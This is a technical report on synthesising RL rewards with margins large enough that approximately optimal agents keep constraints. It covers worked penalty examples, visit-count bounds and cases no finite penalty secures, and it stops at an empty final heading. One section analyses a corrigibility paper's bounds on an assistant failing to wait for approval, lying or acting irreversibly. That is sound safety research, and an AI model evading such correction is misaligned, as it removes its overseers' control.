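# Reward margins that keep constraints satisfied under approximately optimal policies

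## What is asked of a synthesised reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. The agent learns to collect as much reward as it can, so whoever writes the reward function indirectly determines how the agent will behave. Designers usually write this function by hand, but they can also compute it from constraints on behaviour, such as "never enter this cell" or "never take this action in that state". The result is called a synthesised reward. It works if an agent that maximises it satisfies the constraints, but real agents seldom reach the exact maximum. If the best behaviour that violates the constraints earns almost as much reward as the best behaviour that satisfies them, an agent that falls slightly short of the maximum may well violate them. The difference in reward between these two behaviours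 is the reward margin, and the practical problem is how large to make it.

A designer who starts from constraints must first decide which behaviours the reward ranks highest and by how much. Much work on reward design instead takes the task as given and aims to speed up learning. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), for example, a teacher who already knows the best policy designs rewards that help a learner reach it sooner.

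### States, policies and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives its usual current definition. A finite MDP has a finite set of states, the situations the agent can be in, and a finite set of actions. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. It depends only on the current state and action, not on the history, which is what "Markov" means here. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t.

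A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state, while a randomised policy gives each action a probability. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The value V^π(s) is the expected return from following π starting in s. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following π. The optimal value V\*(s) and optimal action value Q\*(s, a) are the highest that any policy can achieve. At least one deterministic policy attains the optimal value in every state, so much of the theory compares only deterministic policies.

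Chi and colleagues scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so that no value exceeds 1/(1-γ). Enforcing constraints requires penalties, so rewards in this report can be negative and of any size.

### From constraints to a reward

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe the step from a task to a reward using two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice must first specify a task, then look for a reward that conveys it to Bob, an agent that maximises whatever reward she gives him. The simplest specification is a set of acceptable policies. If Alice has finer preferences, she can instead rank policies, from excellent ones down to ones that Bob must avoid, and may leave some pairs unranked. She can also rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of some fixed length, if she cares about how Bob reaches a goal and how long he takes. A reward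 function realises the task when the start-state values of the policies, or the returns of the trajectories, satisfy Alice's specification.

"Never enter this cell" is a task of the first type. It splits the deterministic policies into acceptable and violating ones. Not every such split has a reward that realises it, but a linear program finds one when it exists.

In this report, a policy is violating if it breaks at least one constraint in a situation it can reach. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) uses the same convention. It lists the allowed actions for each state and calls a policy admissible if it takes an allowed action in every state it has some chance of visiting. Choices in other states can be ignored because two policies that differ only in states neither ever visits earn the same return under every reward function.

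Abel and colleagues also tried a synthesised reward on a small grid with a goal cell and a fire cell, in which a move slips sideways with probability 0.35. They named two extremely cautious policies as acceptable. In both, an agent beside the fire heads in a safe direction and relies on slips to make progress. They then ran Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates action values from experience, 50 times under the synthesised reward and 50 times under the usual hand-written one, +1 for the goal and -1 for the fire. With the synthesised reward, the learned policy soon matched one of the two acceptable policies. With the usual reward, it levelled off slightly short of a match. More training would not have closed this gap, because the usual reward, though it looks sensible, makes somewhat different policies optimal. The comparison of learning speed is uneven, because the synthesised reward already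 contains a good deal of knowledge about which policies are acceptable.

### A shortcut through a forbidden cell

A smaller example shows why the size of a penalty matters. Let γ = 0.9. From the start cell, the agent can walk round to the goal in three moves or cut through a forbidden cell and arrive in two. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Entering the forbidden cell gives a reward of −c. All other moves give a reward of 0, and all moves are deterministic.

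On the safe path the agent collects the 1 on its third move, where rewards count 0.9² = 0.81 of face value. The safe path is therefore worth 0.81. On the shortcut the agent pays c on its first move, at full weight, and collects the 1 on its second, at weight 0.9. The shortcut is worth 0.9 - c. The gap between them is

0.81 - (0.9 - c) = c - 0.09.

Without a penalty, the shortcut is worth 0.09 more than the safe path because it arrives one move earlier. Any penalty c above 0.09 reverses the order. With c = 0.091, the safe path is worth 0.81 and the shortcut 0.809, so an agent that maximises exactly will never enter the forbidden cell.

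An agent that is slightly worse than optimal may follow any ε-optimal policy, meaning one whose value from the start state is at most ε below the best possible. If ε is 0.05, the shortcut at c = 0.091 qualifies, since it loses only 0.001. To rule it out, the designer needs c - 0.09 > 0.05, so c must exceed 0.14. Banihashem and colleagues similarly require every deterministic policy within ε of the best to be admissible. They multiply returns by (1-γ), so a loss of 0.05 here is a loss of 0.005 on their scale. Chi and colleagues use a stricter definition of accuracy, under which a policy must come within ε of the optimum from every state. More policies meet the start-state definition, which makes it harder to design a reward for, because a policy can do very badly in a state it seldom reaches and still lose little value from the start.

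A planner can also fall short of optimal by acting on inaccurate value estimates. Suppose it takes the action with the highest estimated value, and each estimate may be wrong by up to 0.05. The safe move can then look 0.05 worse than it is and the shortcut 0.05 better, so c has to exceed 0.19 instead of 0.14.

An agent that randomises, favouring better actions without always taking them, will sometimes take the shortcut at any finite c. A larger c makes this rarer, and the designer has to decide what frequency is acceptable. In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces an exact table of values or actions, training often ends before the policy is optimal. Usually nobody knows how far short it falls, so there is no number to use in place of 0.05. The c that the designer needs therefore depends on the agent, even when the cell and the constraint stay the same.

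### Policy margin and action gap

The policy margin, m, is the start-state value of the best acceptable policy minus that of the best violating deterministic policy. In the example, m = c - 0.09. The definition excludes randomised violating policies because the margin could never be positive if they counted. For instance, an agent that randomly takes the shortcut in one run in a thousand violates the constraint but loses only a thousandth of m.

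A positive margin is a weaker condition than either of the two that Abel and colleagues use for sets of acceptable policies. Their main condition requires all acceptable policies to be exactly optimal and all others to be worse. Their looser condition lets acceptable policies differ in value, provided that each beats every violating policy. Suppose the agent can also wait in the start cell. An agent that waits forever breaks no constraint and earns 0. Under the looser condition, waiting forever must beat the shortcut, so 0 > 0.9 - c and c must exceed 0.9, ten times the 0.09 that exact optimisers require. Under the main condition, waiting forever must be worth as much as walking to the goal, so the agent has no reason to go there. A designer who only wants the agent to stay out of the forbidden cell needs neither condition, and does not need to reward the many useless policies that constraints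 tend to allow.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) uses a more selective version, with a list of good policies and a list of bad ones. A reward succeeds if every good policy is optimal and no bad one is. If the safe path is on the good list and the shortcut is on the bad list, both c = 0.091 and c = 10 pass this test. All these conditions are strict inequalities, so they don't require a margin of any particular size.

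The second measure, the action gap g, is local to a state. It is the optimal value of that state minus the optimal action value of the best constraint-violating action. In the start cell this is 0.81 - (0.9 - c) = c - 0.09, which equals the policy margin only because the agent faces the choice once, on its first move. If the agent instead reaches the fork two moves after the start, and c = 0.15, the action gap at the fork is still 0.06, but the difference in value at the start is discounted by 0.9² to 0.0486. An agent that may lose 0.05 can then take the shortcut.

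The policy margin can also be larger than the action gap. In an example from Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, an agent repeatedly chooses between eating cake, which gives a reward of 1 but leads half the time to a permanently bad state, and abstaining, which gives no reward. Eating once and then always abstaining lowers the value by a small amount x compared with never eating. Eating at every opportunity lowers it by x/(1 - γ/2), which is about 1.8x at γ = 0.9. If the constraint forbids cake, the action gap is x and the policy margin is 1.8x. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) makes the general point that an action gap measures the value lost by departing from the optimal action just once, so it does not measure the difference in value between two policies.

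The terms vary in the literature. That 2019 paper proposes a "policy gap", the smallest difference in value at a state between a policy and any other that acts differently there. *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same phrase for the amount by which a given policy falls below the optimum. Bellemare and colleagues define the action gap as the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, whether or not the second best violates a constraint. For example, with waiting allowed in the start cell and c above 0.171, the second-best action is to wait for one move and then walk, worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The usual action gap then stays at 0.081 as c increases, while the gap to the violating action grows.

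When the action gap is small, choosing the wrong action loses little return but can still violate a constraint, so a theorem that bounds lost return does not by itself bound violations. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) uses small gaps to explain why agents with quite poor value estimates often perform almost optimally. With two actions, the agent picks the right one if the estimation error is below half the gap. If the gap is tiny, the agent may pick the wrong one, but it then loses almost no return. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) makes the same point about gaps that are small compared with the noise. But at c = 0.091, an agent that mistakes the shortcut for the better route loses only 0.001 of return and still goes through the forbidden cell.

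### Multiplying every reward by a constant

Multiplying every reward by 100 seems to be an easy way to get a large margin. The reward for the goal becomes 100 and the penalty for the forbidden cell 9.1. The safe path is then worth 81 and the shortcut 80.9, so the margin grows from 0.001 to 0.1. An agent whose policy may be up to 0.05 below optimal then avoids the forbidden cell.

Whether multiplying the rewards by 100 improves anything depends on what happens to the 0.05. Value iteration, a standard planning method, computes action values in repeated sweeps, each of which multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Chi and colleagues give a bound on the number of sweeps needed to reach an error of ε, which is 1/(1-γ) times the logarithm of the starting error divided by ε. If the estimates start at zero, multiplying the rewards by 100 also multiplies the starting error by 100, which at γ =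 0.9 raises the bound by about 46 sweeps for the same ε. Keeping the original rewards and requiring an error 100 times smaller would raise the bound by the same amount. If the planner first rescales its rewards to lie between 0 and 1, as much of the theory does, the factor of 100 disappears before planning starts.

A measure that does not depend on units is therefore useful. The relative margin is the policy margin divided by the range of returns that the reward allows. If single rewards run from r_min to r_max, returns must lie in an interval of width (r_max - r_min)/(1-γ). In the example, this width is 10(1 + c) when the goal gives a reward of 1.

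| Goal pays | Forbidden cell costs | Safe path | Shortcut | Policy margin | Relative margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.81 | 0.809 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 81 | 80.9 | 0.1 | 0.00009 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.81 | -0.1 | 0.91 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.81 | -9.1 | 9.91 | 0.090 |

Instead of dividing by a range, *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) divides the action gap in a state by the largest action value there. Scaling the rewards does not change this ratio either, but adding extra reward everywhere makes it smaller. One of the paper's experiments deliberately shrinks it by adding 100 to all action values. The relative margin stays the same under such a shift if every policy gains the same amount, because the difference between two policies and the width of the range do not change.

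Raising the penalty c while keeping the goal reward at 1 increases the relative margin, as the lower rows of the table show, but the increase levels off. The range allows for a penalty at every step, while an agent on the shortcut incurs it only once, so with a reward of this form the relative margin stays below 1 - γ = 0.1 however large the penalty is.

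## How a value gap limits violations by near-optimal policies

In any finite MDP, an agent that follows a deterministic policy and may lose up to ε of return is sure to satisfy its constraints if the policy margin m is larger than ε, and may violate them otherwise. But the designer sets rewards for single actions, and how much each reward changes the value at the start depends on how soon and how often the agent reaches the state where it applies. At γ = 0.9, the action gap must be almost 200 times as large for a hazard the agent meets after fifty moves as for the same hazard at the start.

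### The margin must exceed ε

Suppose a finite MDP has both acceptable and violating deterministic policies. It has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a best acceptable one, with start-state value A, and a best violating one, with start-state value B. Define the margin as m = A - B. The claim is that every ε-optimal deterministic policy is acceptable exactly when m > ε.

Let A be the highest value of any policy that satisfies the constraints, B the highest value of any policy that violates them, and m = A - B. If m > ε ≥ 0, then A is the optimal value. A violating policy has value at most B = A - m < A - ε, so it is not ε-optimal.

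If m ≤ ε, at least one ε-optimal policy violates the constraints. When m ≥ 0, A is the optimal value, and the best violating policy falls short of it by m, which is at most ε. When m < 0, the best violating policy is optimal.

Whether a margin of exactly ε is enough depends on the definition of near-optimal. Banihashem and colleagues count a policy as near-optimal only if it loses strictly less than ε, so under their definition it is enough. Their experiments use ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 by default. Dividing ε by 1-γ to undo their scaling gives 1, so a near-optimal policy can lose just under 1. In the shortcut example, where m = c - 0.09, the penalty c must then be at least 1.09.

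The looser of the two conditions that Abel and colleagues place on a reward also uses an ε. That ε bounds how far an acceptable policy falls below the optimum, so it describes the reward, whereas the ε in the theorem describes the agent. The designer has to know or assume the agent's ε before choosing the reward.

### Where a policy loses its return

To get from the margin to rewards in single states, the designer needs to know which decisions cost a policy its return. The performance difference lemma answers this. For any policy π and start state s₀,

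V\*(s₀) - V^π(s₀) = Σ_s η^π(s) Σ_a π(a | s) [V\*(s) - Q\*(s, a)].

Here η^π(s) is the discounted visit count, the expected number of visits π makes to s, with a visit at time t weighted by γ^t. The bracket is the gap of action a, the value the agent loses by taking a once in s and then acting optimally. A deterministic policy takes one action in each state, so the inner sum has a single term, and the return the policy loses is the sum over states of its discounted visit count times the gap of the action it takes there.

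The proof follows the agent through a run. At time t it is in state s_t, takes action a_t and receives r_t. By definition, Q\*(s_t, a_t) is the expected value of r_t + γV\*(s_{t+1}), so the gap at time t is on average

V\*(s_t) - r_t - γV\*(s_{t+1}).

When we multiply this by γ^t and sum over all t, the last term at each step cancels the first term at the next. This leaves V\*(s₀) minus the discounted rewards, and the expected sum of those rewards is V^π(s₀).

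*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives this proof for discounted returns and credits the lemma to a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces the lemma to Howard in 1960. The 2025 paper scales the visit counts to add up to 1, so it has a factor of 1/(1-γ) in front of the sum. That factor disappears with unnormalised counts.

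The cake example from Bellemare and colleagues, where eating once lowers the expected return by x, provides a quick check. An agent that always eats is still in the choosing state after t meals with probability 0.5^t, so its discounted visit count there is 1/(1 - γ/2). Multiplying this count by x gives the same loss as the direct calculation.

The formula uses the suboptimal policy's visits. Another version of the lemma uses the optimal policy's visits and the suboptimal policy's action values. It is less useful here because it gives zero weight to states that the optimal policy never enters, and the suboptimal policy may violate a constraint in one of those states.

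### The gap that one state needs

Suppose a deterministic policy π reaches state s and takes a forbidden action there. No term in the lemma's sum is negative, because no action is worth more than the optimal value. The total loss is therefore at least the term for s, which is at least η^π(s) g(s), where g(s) is the action gap. If η^π(s) g(s) > ε, then the policy is not ε-optimal.

Different policies reach s at different times and with different probabilities, and the designer has to cover all of them. Let η_min(s) be the smallest discounted visit count of any deterministic policy that reaches s and violates there. Then no ε-optimal deterministic policy violates in s if

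g(s) > ε / η_min(s).

If this holds in every state where the agent could violate a constraint, the policy margin exceeds ε. The same quotient appears in a reward that Banihashem and colleagues derive for MDPs in which actions do not affect the next state. They divide ε by a visit frequency. Both include the factor (1-γ), so the quotient is the same with or without it.

The condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary, because it ignores every other loss on the way to s. Suppose a fork is worth 0.81 to an agent that behaves optimally there, and the agent can reach it in two moves or by a detour of twenty. The detour gives a visit count of 0.9²⁰ = 0.12, so for ε = 0.1 the formula requires a gap of 0.82. However, the detour also delays the goal by 18 moves, which lowers the start-state value from 0.656 to 0.098. That loss of 0.558 is far more than ε, even before the agent does anything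 forbidden. Only the direct route matters, and its visit count is 0.81, so a gap above 0.123 is enough.

The gap the designer needs also has a lower limit. If a policy reaches s and acts optimally everywhere except there, where it takes the best forbidden action, its loss is exactly g(s) times its own visit count for s. To rule this policy out, the gap must exceed ε divided by that count. This is often the figure to use for a state on the optimal route, and it gives the right answer in the detour example.

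If every action in a state is forbidden, one of them is still optimal there, so the action gap is zero whatever the reward. A policy can avoid a violation only by staying out of that state, so the designer can treat every action that may lead into it as forbidden too, and repeat this step backwards as far as necessary. This doesn't change which policies violate the constraints unless the run starts in such a state, in which case no policy is acceptable.

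Chi and colleagues use a stricter definition of accuracy that applies in every state, so the visit count no longer matters. If a policy that meets this definition took a forbidden action in s, its value there would be at most V\*(s) - g(s). A gap g(s) larger than ε therefore rules the action out, even if the agent reaches s late or is unlikely to reach it. Whether a designer can rely on this depends on how the agent finds its policy. A planner that computes values for all states can meet the stricter definition, but an agent that learns by acting from the start state may not, because it has little experience of states it seldom reaches.

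### Late and unlikely hazards

If the agent meets a hazard once, after exactly t moves, the visit count is γ^t. The table shows the action gap needed for ε = 0.1.

| Moves before the hazard | Visit count at γ = 0.9 | Gap must exceed, γ = 0.9 | Gap must exceed, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.0052 | 19.4 | 0.17 |
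| 100 | 0.000027 | 3,765 | 0.27 |

In the shortcut example, where the goal reward is 1, the penalty must exceed 0.91 if the agent has to walk 20 moves to the fork, and 19.49 if it has to walk 50.

The last column makes the higher discount factor look slightly better than it should, because returns can be ten times as large at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9, and an agent's shortfall may well grow with them. But even with ε = 1, a hazard after 50 moves requires a gap of only 1.65.

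Dangerous states that the agent may never reach also have small visit counts. Suppose the agent reaches such a state after 10 moves with probability 0.05. The visit count is 0.05 × 0.349 = 0.0174, so for ε = 0.05 the gap must exceed 2.87. With a gap of 2.5, the agent could plan to take the forbidden action whenever it reached that state, and its expected value from the start would fall by only 0.044, which is less than ε.

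Repeated visits reduce the gap needed. If the agent faces the same choice at every step and a violation does not end the run, the visit count at γ = 0.9 is 10, so a gap just over 0.01 is enough for ε = 0.1.

The effect of time comes entirely from discounting. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) proves the corresponding identity for undiscounted tasks that end, with costs in place of rewards. A policy's excess cost is the expected sum, over the states it visits before the end, of the extra cost of the actions it takes. In these tasks, a hazard that the agent is certain to meet once has a visit count of 1 whether it comes after two moves or two hundred, so the gap only has to exceed ε. Probability still affects the required gap, which must exceed 20ε for a hazard that the agent meets in one run in twenty.

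With discounting, limiting the size of rewards also limits how far ahead they can enforce a constraint. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, values lie between 0 and 10. The starting values of two policies that act alike for the first 44 moves then differ by at most 0.9⁴⁴ × 10 = 0.097. No rewards in this range can stop an agent with ε = 0.1 from violating the constraint at a hazard it first meets after 44 moves.

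### Randomised policies

Since a randomised policy can violate rarely at almost no loss, a gap can only limit how often it does so. The lemma gives this limit too. Let g now be the smallest action gap over all states in which the agent could violate, and suppose it is positive. Each forbidden action at time t adds at least γ^t g to the expected loss, and all other actions add zero or more. The total loss is at most ε, so

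expected discounted number of violating actions ≤ ε / g.

This holds for any ε-optimal policy, including one that changes during a run. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) proves the lemma in the form needed here, where one policy is fixed and the other may vary with time.

In the shortcut example, a penalty of 1.09 gives a gap of 1. With ε = 0.05, the agent can take the shortcut in at most 5% of runs. An agent that takes it in 5% of runs loses exactly 0.05, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. If the agent returned to the fork at every step, its discounted visits would total 10, and by the same bound it could violate the constraint on at most 0.5% of them, with early visits counting for more.

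The bound is loose when the agent makes harmless mistakes, because ε covers every loss, including those from slow routes and needless waiting. If ε is 0.05, an agent that loses 0.04 by dawdling can lose at most 0.01 through violations, but a designer who knows only ε cannot rely on this smaller limit.

A designer usually wants to know the chance of any violation within some number of moves, but the value gap limits only the discounted count of violations. A violation at or before time T adds at least γ^T to that count, so the probability of one is at most ε/(gγ^T). With a gap of 1, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 5% for the first move, 41% for time 20, and over 100% from time 29 onwards. An agent that commits no violations for 29 moves and then violates once with certainty has a discounted count of only 0.047, which is within the limit of 0.05. To keep the probability below 1% up to time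 20, the designer needs a gap of about 41.

The same argument applies to an agent that is still learning. Theorists often measure learning by regret, the total return that the agent loses over all its training runs compared with an optimal policy. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025) defines regret for undiscounted runs of fixed length, and defines the gap of an action as V\* - Q\*, as here. Summing the lemma over the runs shows that the expected number of violating actions during training is at most the regret divided by g. If the regret is 200 and the gap is 2, the agent violates at most 100 times on average, however many runs it trains for. The "minimum gap" in this literature is the smallest positive gap of any action, forbidden or not. It can be far smaller than g, so using it in place of g can give a correct but needlessly weak bound.

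### A bound for agents that should accept correction

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies this reasoning to corrigible agents, which let people correct them or switch them off. It models an assistant that can act on its own, switch itself off, or wait for a person's approval. The assistant's reward is a weighted sum of five parts. The first has the largest weight and rewards waiting for approval. The others reward, in order, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task.

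From the weights, Nayebi computes three safety margins, Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃. They correspond to three types of failure, which are not waiting for approval, lying, and taking an irreversible step. For a single round of interaction he proves that

probability of failure ≤ ε (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

This has the form of the ε/g bound, with one term for each type of failure. If each margin is at least 1 and ε = 0.05, the assistant fails at most 15% of the time. Here ε has a broader definition than before. It is the return the planner loses plus four times the largest error in the learned reward, so a largest error of 0.01 adds 0.04 to ε.

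The theorem for many rounds is much weaker. Its margins compare immediate rewards, but a failure now might increase later rewards. Nayebi therefore subtracts from each margin the most that later rewards could add, 2B_max γ/(1-γ), where B_max is the largest possible reward in one round. At γ = 0.9, the subtracted amount is 18 B_max. The theorem assumes that every margin stays positive after the subtraction. Since Δ₃ is no larger than the fourth weight and B_max is more than four times that weight, this requires γ to be below 1/9, so the theorem as stated covers only assistants that give almost no weight to the future. The theorem also multiplies the bound by the sum of γ^(-t) over the rounds, which grows rapidly with the number of rounds for the same reason that late hazards need large gaps.

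The action gap needs no such subtraction, because Q\* already includes everything that follows from an action. But it takes more computation, because it requires the optimal values of the whole MDP, while Nayebi's margins can be calculated directly from the weights.

### Computing the margin

Checking whether m > ε for a given reward requires computing two values. One is the value of the best acceptable policy, which is easy to find when the constraints forbid particular actions in particular states. The designer deletes the forbidden actions, deletes any state left without actions along with the actions that may lead to it, and solves the smaller MDP.

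The value of the best violating policy, B, is easy to find if every policy reaches every state with positive probability. For each forbidden action a in state s, the designer makes a the only action available in s and solves the resulting MDP. The solution is the best policy that takes a in s, and it violates a constraint because it has a positive probability of reaching s. B is the highest value among these solutions. This method requires solving one MDP per forbidden action, which is feasible whenever the original MDP can be solved.

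As Banihashem and colleagues note, earlier work on forcing an agent to adopt one target policy made this assumption about reachability. The assumption fails in many ordinary environments. Suppose a grid has a side room with a forbidden action, and the optimal route never enters the room. The best policy that would take the forbidden action there also never enters the room, so it is optimal and breaks no constraint. The procedure above still counts it as violating and reports a margin of zero, as it does whenever an optimal policy avoids some state with a forbidden action. The procedure never overstates the margin, so a positive result is safe to use.

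To correct this, the designer must look for the best policy that both reaches s and takes a there, which is hard in general. For example, suppose an agent travels a map of one-way streets and earns 1 for each move until it enters junction s. There it can take a forbidden or an allowed action, both of which earn nothing and end the run. A deterministic policy that returns to a junction will repeat the same loop forever, so a policy that reaches s visits each junction at most once. The best violating policy therefore takes the longest route from the start to s that repeats no junction. Finding that route is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works for every map, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

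The local condition avoids the search over policies, but it needs η_min(s), which on the same map also depends on the longest route. A cruder lower bound is always available. A policy that can reach s can do so without repeating a state, in at most |S| - 1 moves, where |S| is the number of states. If every possible transition has a probability of at least p, the visit count is at least (γp)^(|S|-1). For 12 states, γ = 0.9 and moves that never fail, this gives 0.31, so a gap of 0.32 is enough for ε = 0.1. If the least likely transition has a probability of 0.1, the same formula gives a gap of about 32 billion, which is too large to use in practice. The true requirement is usually far smaller, but finding it takes an analysis of the particular environment.

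A designer can also decide that very rare visits do not matter. In a footnote, Banihashem and colleagues mention applying a constraint in a state only if the policy's visit frequency there reaches some threshold. With a threshold of 0.01 on the discounted visit count, or 0.001 on their scale at γ = 0.9, a gap above 10 is enough for ε = 0.1 in every state. The agent may then plan to violate the constraint in states below the threshold. This may be acceptable for a scratched wall, but some constraints exist because of rare events.

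These calculations use the transition probabilities. If the designer knows that a hazard may arise after 10 moves but not how likely it is, the visit count is unknown. For ε = 0.05, the required gap is 2.87 if the hazard's probability is 0.05 and 28.7 if it is 0.005, and the gap grows without limit as the probability falls. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, study a related problem, in which a program must turn a specification into a reward when it can sample transitions but has no access to their probabilities. They measure safety by the probability that a run stays in safe states forever, and they call a translation robust if policies that are nearly optimal for the reward are also nearly optimal for the specification. They prove that no robust translation exists from safety specifications to discounted rewards,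 even if the program may also modify the MDP.

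## Constraints that no finite margin can secure

Raising the penalty fails against some agents and for some constraints. An agent that randomises, or that changes its behaviour over time, can violate a constraint and still lose less than any fixed ε. Other constraints, such as a limit on how often the agent may enter a cell, leave a margin of zero whatever the reward. In most of these cases the designer can restore a guarantee, but only by changing something else, such as the agent's memory, the length of a run or the way rewards add up.

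### Rare violations

An agent that follows the best violating policy in a fraction p of runs and an optimal policy in the rest loses pm on average, where m is the margin. For any finite m, this loss stays within ε if p is at most ε/m. In the shortcut example, a penalty of 1,000 gives a margin of 999.91, so an agent with ε = 0.05 can still take the shortcut in one run in 20,000.

Forbidding the agent to randomise at the start of each run makes no difference, because for every policy there is a stationary one, whose choice depends only on the current state, that earns the same expected return under every reward function. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) quotes this standard result. The stationary policy has the same discounted count of violations as the original, though it may have to randomise within states.

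Only an infinite penalty would rule out every mixture. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study an agent that must keep the damage in each run within a fixed budget with probability one. They add a term to each action value. The term is zero if the agent is sure to stay within the budget and minus infinity if there is any chance that it will not. They then split this term off into a separate function that determines which actions the agent may choose from, so the constraint is no longer part of the reward.

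With finite rewards, the designer can require a deterministic policy, for which m > ε is enough, or accept the ε/g limit on the number of violations. The designer can also train a randomised policy and then always take its most likely action. If the agent has only two actions at the fork, this is safe when m > 2ε, because a policy that takes the shortcut at least half the time loses at least m/2. With more actions, or more decisions before the fork, the margin has to be larger, since the rounded policy may often reach states that the original seldom visited. An entropy-regularised agent, which earns a bonus for randomness, never becomes deterministic without rounding, so only the ε/g limit applies to it unless its policy is rounded.

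### Late violations

A deterministic agent can get the same result by using a clock to delay its violation. Suppose it faces the same choice on every move, and each forbidden action reduces its reward by g. If it complies for t moves and then violates once, it loses γ^t g. At γ = 0.9 and g = 1,000, a violation after 94 moves loses just under 0.05. Multiplying g by ten postpones the earliest violation with a loss that small by about 22 moves, but no finite g prevents it.

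A deterministic stationary policy cannot do this. If it takes the forbidden action in some state, it does so on its first visit, so it cannot avoid that action there for 94 moves and then take it. The discounted visit count therefore has a positive minimum over all policies that violate the constraint in that state, and the gap only has to be large enough for that minimum.

A finite horizon also restores the guarantee. If every run ends after H moves, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, including those that depend on the whole history, so a large enough gap rules out every violating one. With 50 moves and no randomness in the environment, a violation on the last move has weight 0.9⁴⁹ = 0.0057, so for ε = 0.05 the gap must exceed 8.7. In a random environment the gap may have to be far larger, because a deterministic policy could violate with very small probability, for example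 only after a die lands on six ten times in a row.

Requiring stationary policies works for runs of any length but excludes some useful behaviour. Castellano and colleagues give an example in which the agent can go left, which earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, or right, which ends the run. If the constraint allows three units of damage, the best policy goes left three times and then right. The only stationary policy guaranteed to stay within the limit always goes right, and it earns the least reward.

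They solve this by adding the remaining budget to the state. With a budget of three, each original state becomes four, and a stationary policy on the larger set of states can now go left three times and then stop. For each action, they also compute the smallest budget needed to take it safely, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. They forbid the action in any state with a smaller budget. Computing these minimum budgets requires only the list of possible transitions, not their probabilities. Overspending is now a forbidden action in particular states, so the designer can penalise it like any other forbidden action, but the size of the penalty still depends on how likely the agent is to reach those states.

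### Policy sets that no reward expresses

Some sets of acceptable policies pose a problem even when the agent is deterministic, stationary and exactly optimal. The standard example from Abel and colleagues has two states and two actions, A and B, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. AB denotes the policy that takes A in the first state and B in the second. The acceptable policies are AB and BA, while AA and BB violate the constraint.

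The difficulty is easiest to see if the agent alternates between the two states whatever it does. Each policy's value is then the sum of what it earns in the first state and what it earns in the second, so

V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB).

If both acceptable policies were worth more than both violating ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The example therefore fails the looser of the two conditions that Abel and colleagues place on a reward, so it also fails the main one.

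If BB is the only violating policy, a reward can meet the looser condition but not the main one. The main condition requires AA, AB and BA to be equally good, and by the equation above, BB must then have the same value. The looser condition only requires all three to beat BB, which can be done by giving a reward of 1 for action A in either state. The table gives the values at γ = 0.9 for this reward and for another that gives 1 for A in the first state and 1 for B in the second.

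| Policy | Value when A pays in both states | Value when A pays in the first state, B in the second |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 10 | 5.26 |
| AB | 5.26 | 10 |
| BA | 4.74 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 4.74 |

Abel and colleagues also show that a set of acceptable policies can meet either condition only if one can get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through a violating policy. This is because policy improvement can reach an optimal policy from any starting point in such steps, and no step lowers the value. There is no such route from AB to BA, because changing one action in AB gives AA or BB, and both are violating policies. Abel and colleagues also tested 200 random sets of policies for each setting in small environments, and nearly every setting had some sets that no reward could express. The share that a reward could express fell as the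 acceptable policies became less alike, which fits the one-state-at-a-time requirement.

These sets are much less of a problem for a designer who only wants to prevent violations. The last column of the table shows a reward for the original task under which AB has a value of 10 and the best violating policy has a value of 5.26. The policy margin is 4.74, so any deterministic agent with a smaller ε satisfies the constraint. A designer can construct such a reward for any task with at least one acceptable deterministic policy by choosing one such policy and giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do, and 0 otherwise. Every policy that behaves differently in a state it reaches then has a lower value.

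The drawback is that the designer has to choose for the agent. Another task from Abel and colleagues, "always move in the same direction" on a grid, allows four policies, but a reward of this kind keeps only one. If the agent should be free to pick its own direction, the state has to include a record of its first move. Any later move in a different direction is then a forbidden action in a particular state, which an ordinary penalty can deter.

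### Limits on how often

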